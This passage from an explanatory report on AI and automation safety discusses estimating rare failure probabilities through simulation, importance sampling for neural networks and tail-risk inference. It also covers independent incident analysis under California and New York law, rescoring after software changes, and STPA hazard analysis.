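| Steady wind as well | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Turbulence as well | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Adding steady wind raised the estimate by a factor of more than 10²⁴. For the version with steady wind but no turbulence, the researchers also tried an existing method, which gave 2 × 10⁻⁴¹, lower than their own estimate by a factor of 10²⁰. They could not explain the difference, and preferred their own figure partly because a higher estimate is more cautious.

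The assumed size of the altimeter errors matters just as much. In the windless version, the aircraft hits the ground only if it flies about 1,400 feet too low and the pilot takes more than about 200 seconds to react. The researchers chose illustrative inputs, including normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 100 feet, so a 1,400-foot error is 14 standard deviations from the average. If one altimeter fault in a million instead made the aircraft fly at least that low, the probability of a collision would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, since the chance of such a slow reaction is e^(−200/30), or about 0.0013. That is still small, but it is 10³⁶ times the published figure for that version.

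The main objection to simulation is that the simulator may omit the case that causes most of the risk, and running it longer will not reveal the omission. For example, a driving simulator that gives the car's software the exact position of every pedestrian cannot produce a crash in which the software fails to recognise a pedestrian.

Near-miss records can expose some of these errors, because splitting also estimates how often a system reaches each danger level. If real cars come within two metres of pedestrians ten times as often as the simulation predicts, the simulation has an error. Agreement is less informative, because a simulation can predict near misses correctly and still be wrong about how often a near miss becomes a crash.

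### Rare failures of learned models

Many narrow systems contain neural networks, whose failures can be hard to find. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses importance sampling, which generates inputs that are likely to cause failures. If the sampling makes an input 1,000 times as common as it really is, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure.

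The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the analyst finds only some of the inputs that cause failures. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian because of low sun in one image per million and because of heavy rain in nine per million. An analyst who generates mainly images with low sun will probably estimate a failure rate of about one per million instead of ten. Occasionally the sample will include a failure in the rain, which gets such a large weight that the estimate jumps.

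Bai and colleagues therefore search for the most likely failing inputs in each separate region. They prove that their sampling is efficient if the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions, and the network is built from piecewise linear functions. Many networks meet the second condition, but images from a city street do not follow a simple known distribution.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes inferring the probability of failures so rare that no search finds an example from the network's internal structure. If a failure requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This assumes that the features activate independently, as multiplying the failure rates of safety barriers does for the barriers. If the same unusual inputs activated all 20 features,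 the true probability could be as high as 1%. The centre's methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling when it described them.

Such estimates also require a program that can recognise a catastrophic output, and the centre does not know how to build a reliable one for a powerful general assistant. Building one is easier for narrow systems. A simulator can check whether two cars have collided, although a medical recommendation that harms a patient years later would be harder to recognise.

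### Independent analysts

A company that scores its own near misses has a reason to assign them low probabilities of catastrophe. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found a further conflict between learning and accountability. Learning requires people to report freely, but a system meant to hold companies accountable may punish those who do. Few systems achieve both aims, so Wei and Heim suggest that a country may need separate ones.

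They also warn that regulators may avoid collecting reports that make the regulators look bad. US aviation relies on NASA and the NTSB, neither of which regulates airlines. The NTSB could also score near misses with driverless cars, which it does not routinely do now. Medical and trading software would need a similar arrangement.

The new AI laws do little to support independent analysis. California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals each year. New York will start sending similar annual summaries to the governor and legislative leaders in 2028. An outside analyst could not score individual events from such totals. Ortega's proposal would go much further by letting a government agency test the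 system involved in an incident, read its documentation and require safety changes from every company with the same problem.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were for risks from advanced AI, using public information up to August. Fewer than 30% of them had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

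### Rescoring after a major change

A driverless car can get new software overnight, whereas a reactor's safety systems may stay much the same for years. Scores from before a major change may be poor estimates of the present risk. Suppose the invented company cuts its remote staff and the halt then fails 40% of the time instead of 20%. If the barriers are independent, an earlier update that scored 0.02 would now score 0.04.

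The analyst should keep both scores, using the original to estimate past risk and the new one to judge what would probably happen if the same event occurred today.

This kind of trigger has a legal precedent. California and New York require a new transparency report when a developer substantially modifies an advanced model, and large developers must explain how they decide what counts as substantial. A rule for driverless cars could list the qualifying changes in advance, such as new sensors, new driving software or expansion to a city with different weather.

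Companies can also rerun old near misses with the new software in a simulator to see whether a fix works in cases engineers already know about. But the engineers may have adjusted the software to those cases, so analysts should also test it on cases the company has not seen.

### Hazard analysis without probabilities

Some safety engineers prefer to look for dangerous situations without estimating how likely they are. One method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends for advanced AI. STPA has four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Second, they map which people and programs send commands to which parts of the system. Third, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Fourth, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

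The argument for STPA is that accidents often come from interactions between parts, even when each part works as designed. The remote halt at the invented car company shows how STPA differs from an event tree. Staff could fail to send the command, send it too late or let cars move again too soon. They could also send it when nothing was wrong, and stop hundreds of cars on railway crossings or in front of ambulances. The calculation for faulty updates treats the halt only as protection, so its accident rate leaves out any harm the halt causes.

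The method can also require little staff time. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and by the company's account an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Such judgements are easier to make in hindsight, and the trial concerned reliability, not physical safety.

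But a list of hazards does not show which ones to fix first, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Aguirre's proposed standard for autonomous systems would require a probability and a reason to believe it, and STPA provides neither. A rough probability can be enough for many decisions. For the invented fleet, estimates of 0.002 and 0.005 accidents a year would probably lead to the same decision, whereas an estimate of 0.2 would justify stopping updates at once.

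Analysts can use STPA to decide which branches an event tree needs, then use near-miss reports and tests to estimate the probabilities. An STPA of the 737 MAX would have had to consider what happens if the automatic trim pushes the nose down at the wrong time. Boeing could have asked that question during design, without knowing how often the sensor failed. The FAA needed a failure rate later, when it had to decide how urgently to fix aircraft already in service.
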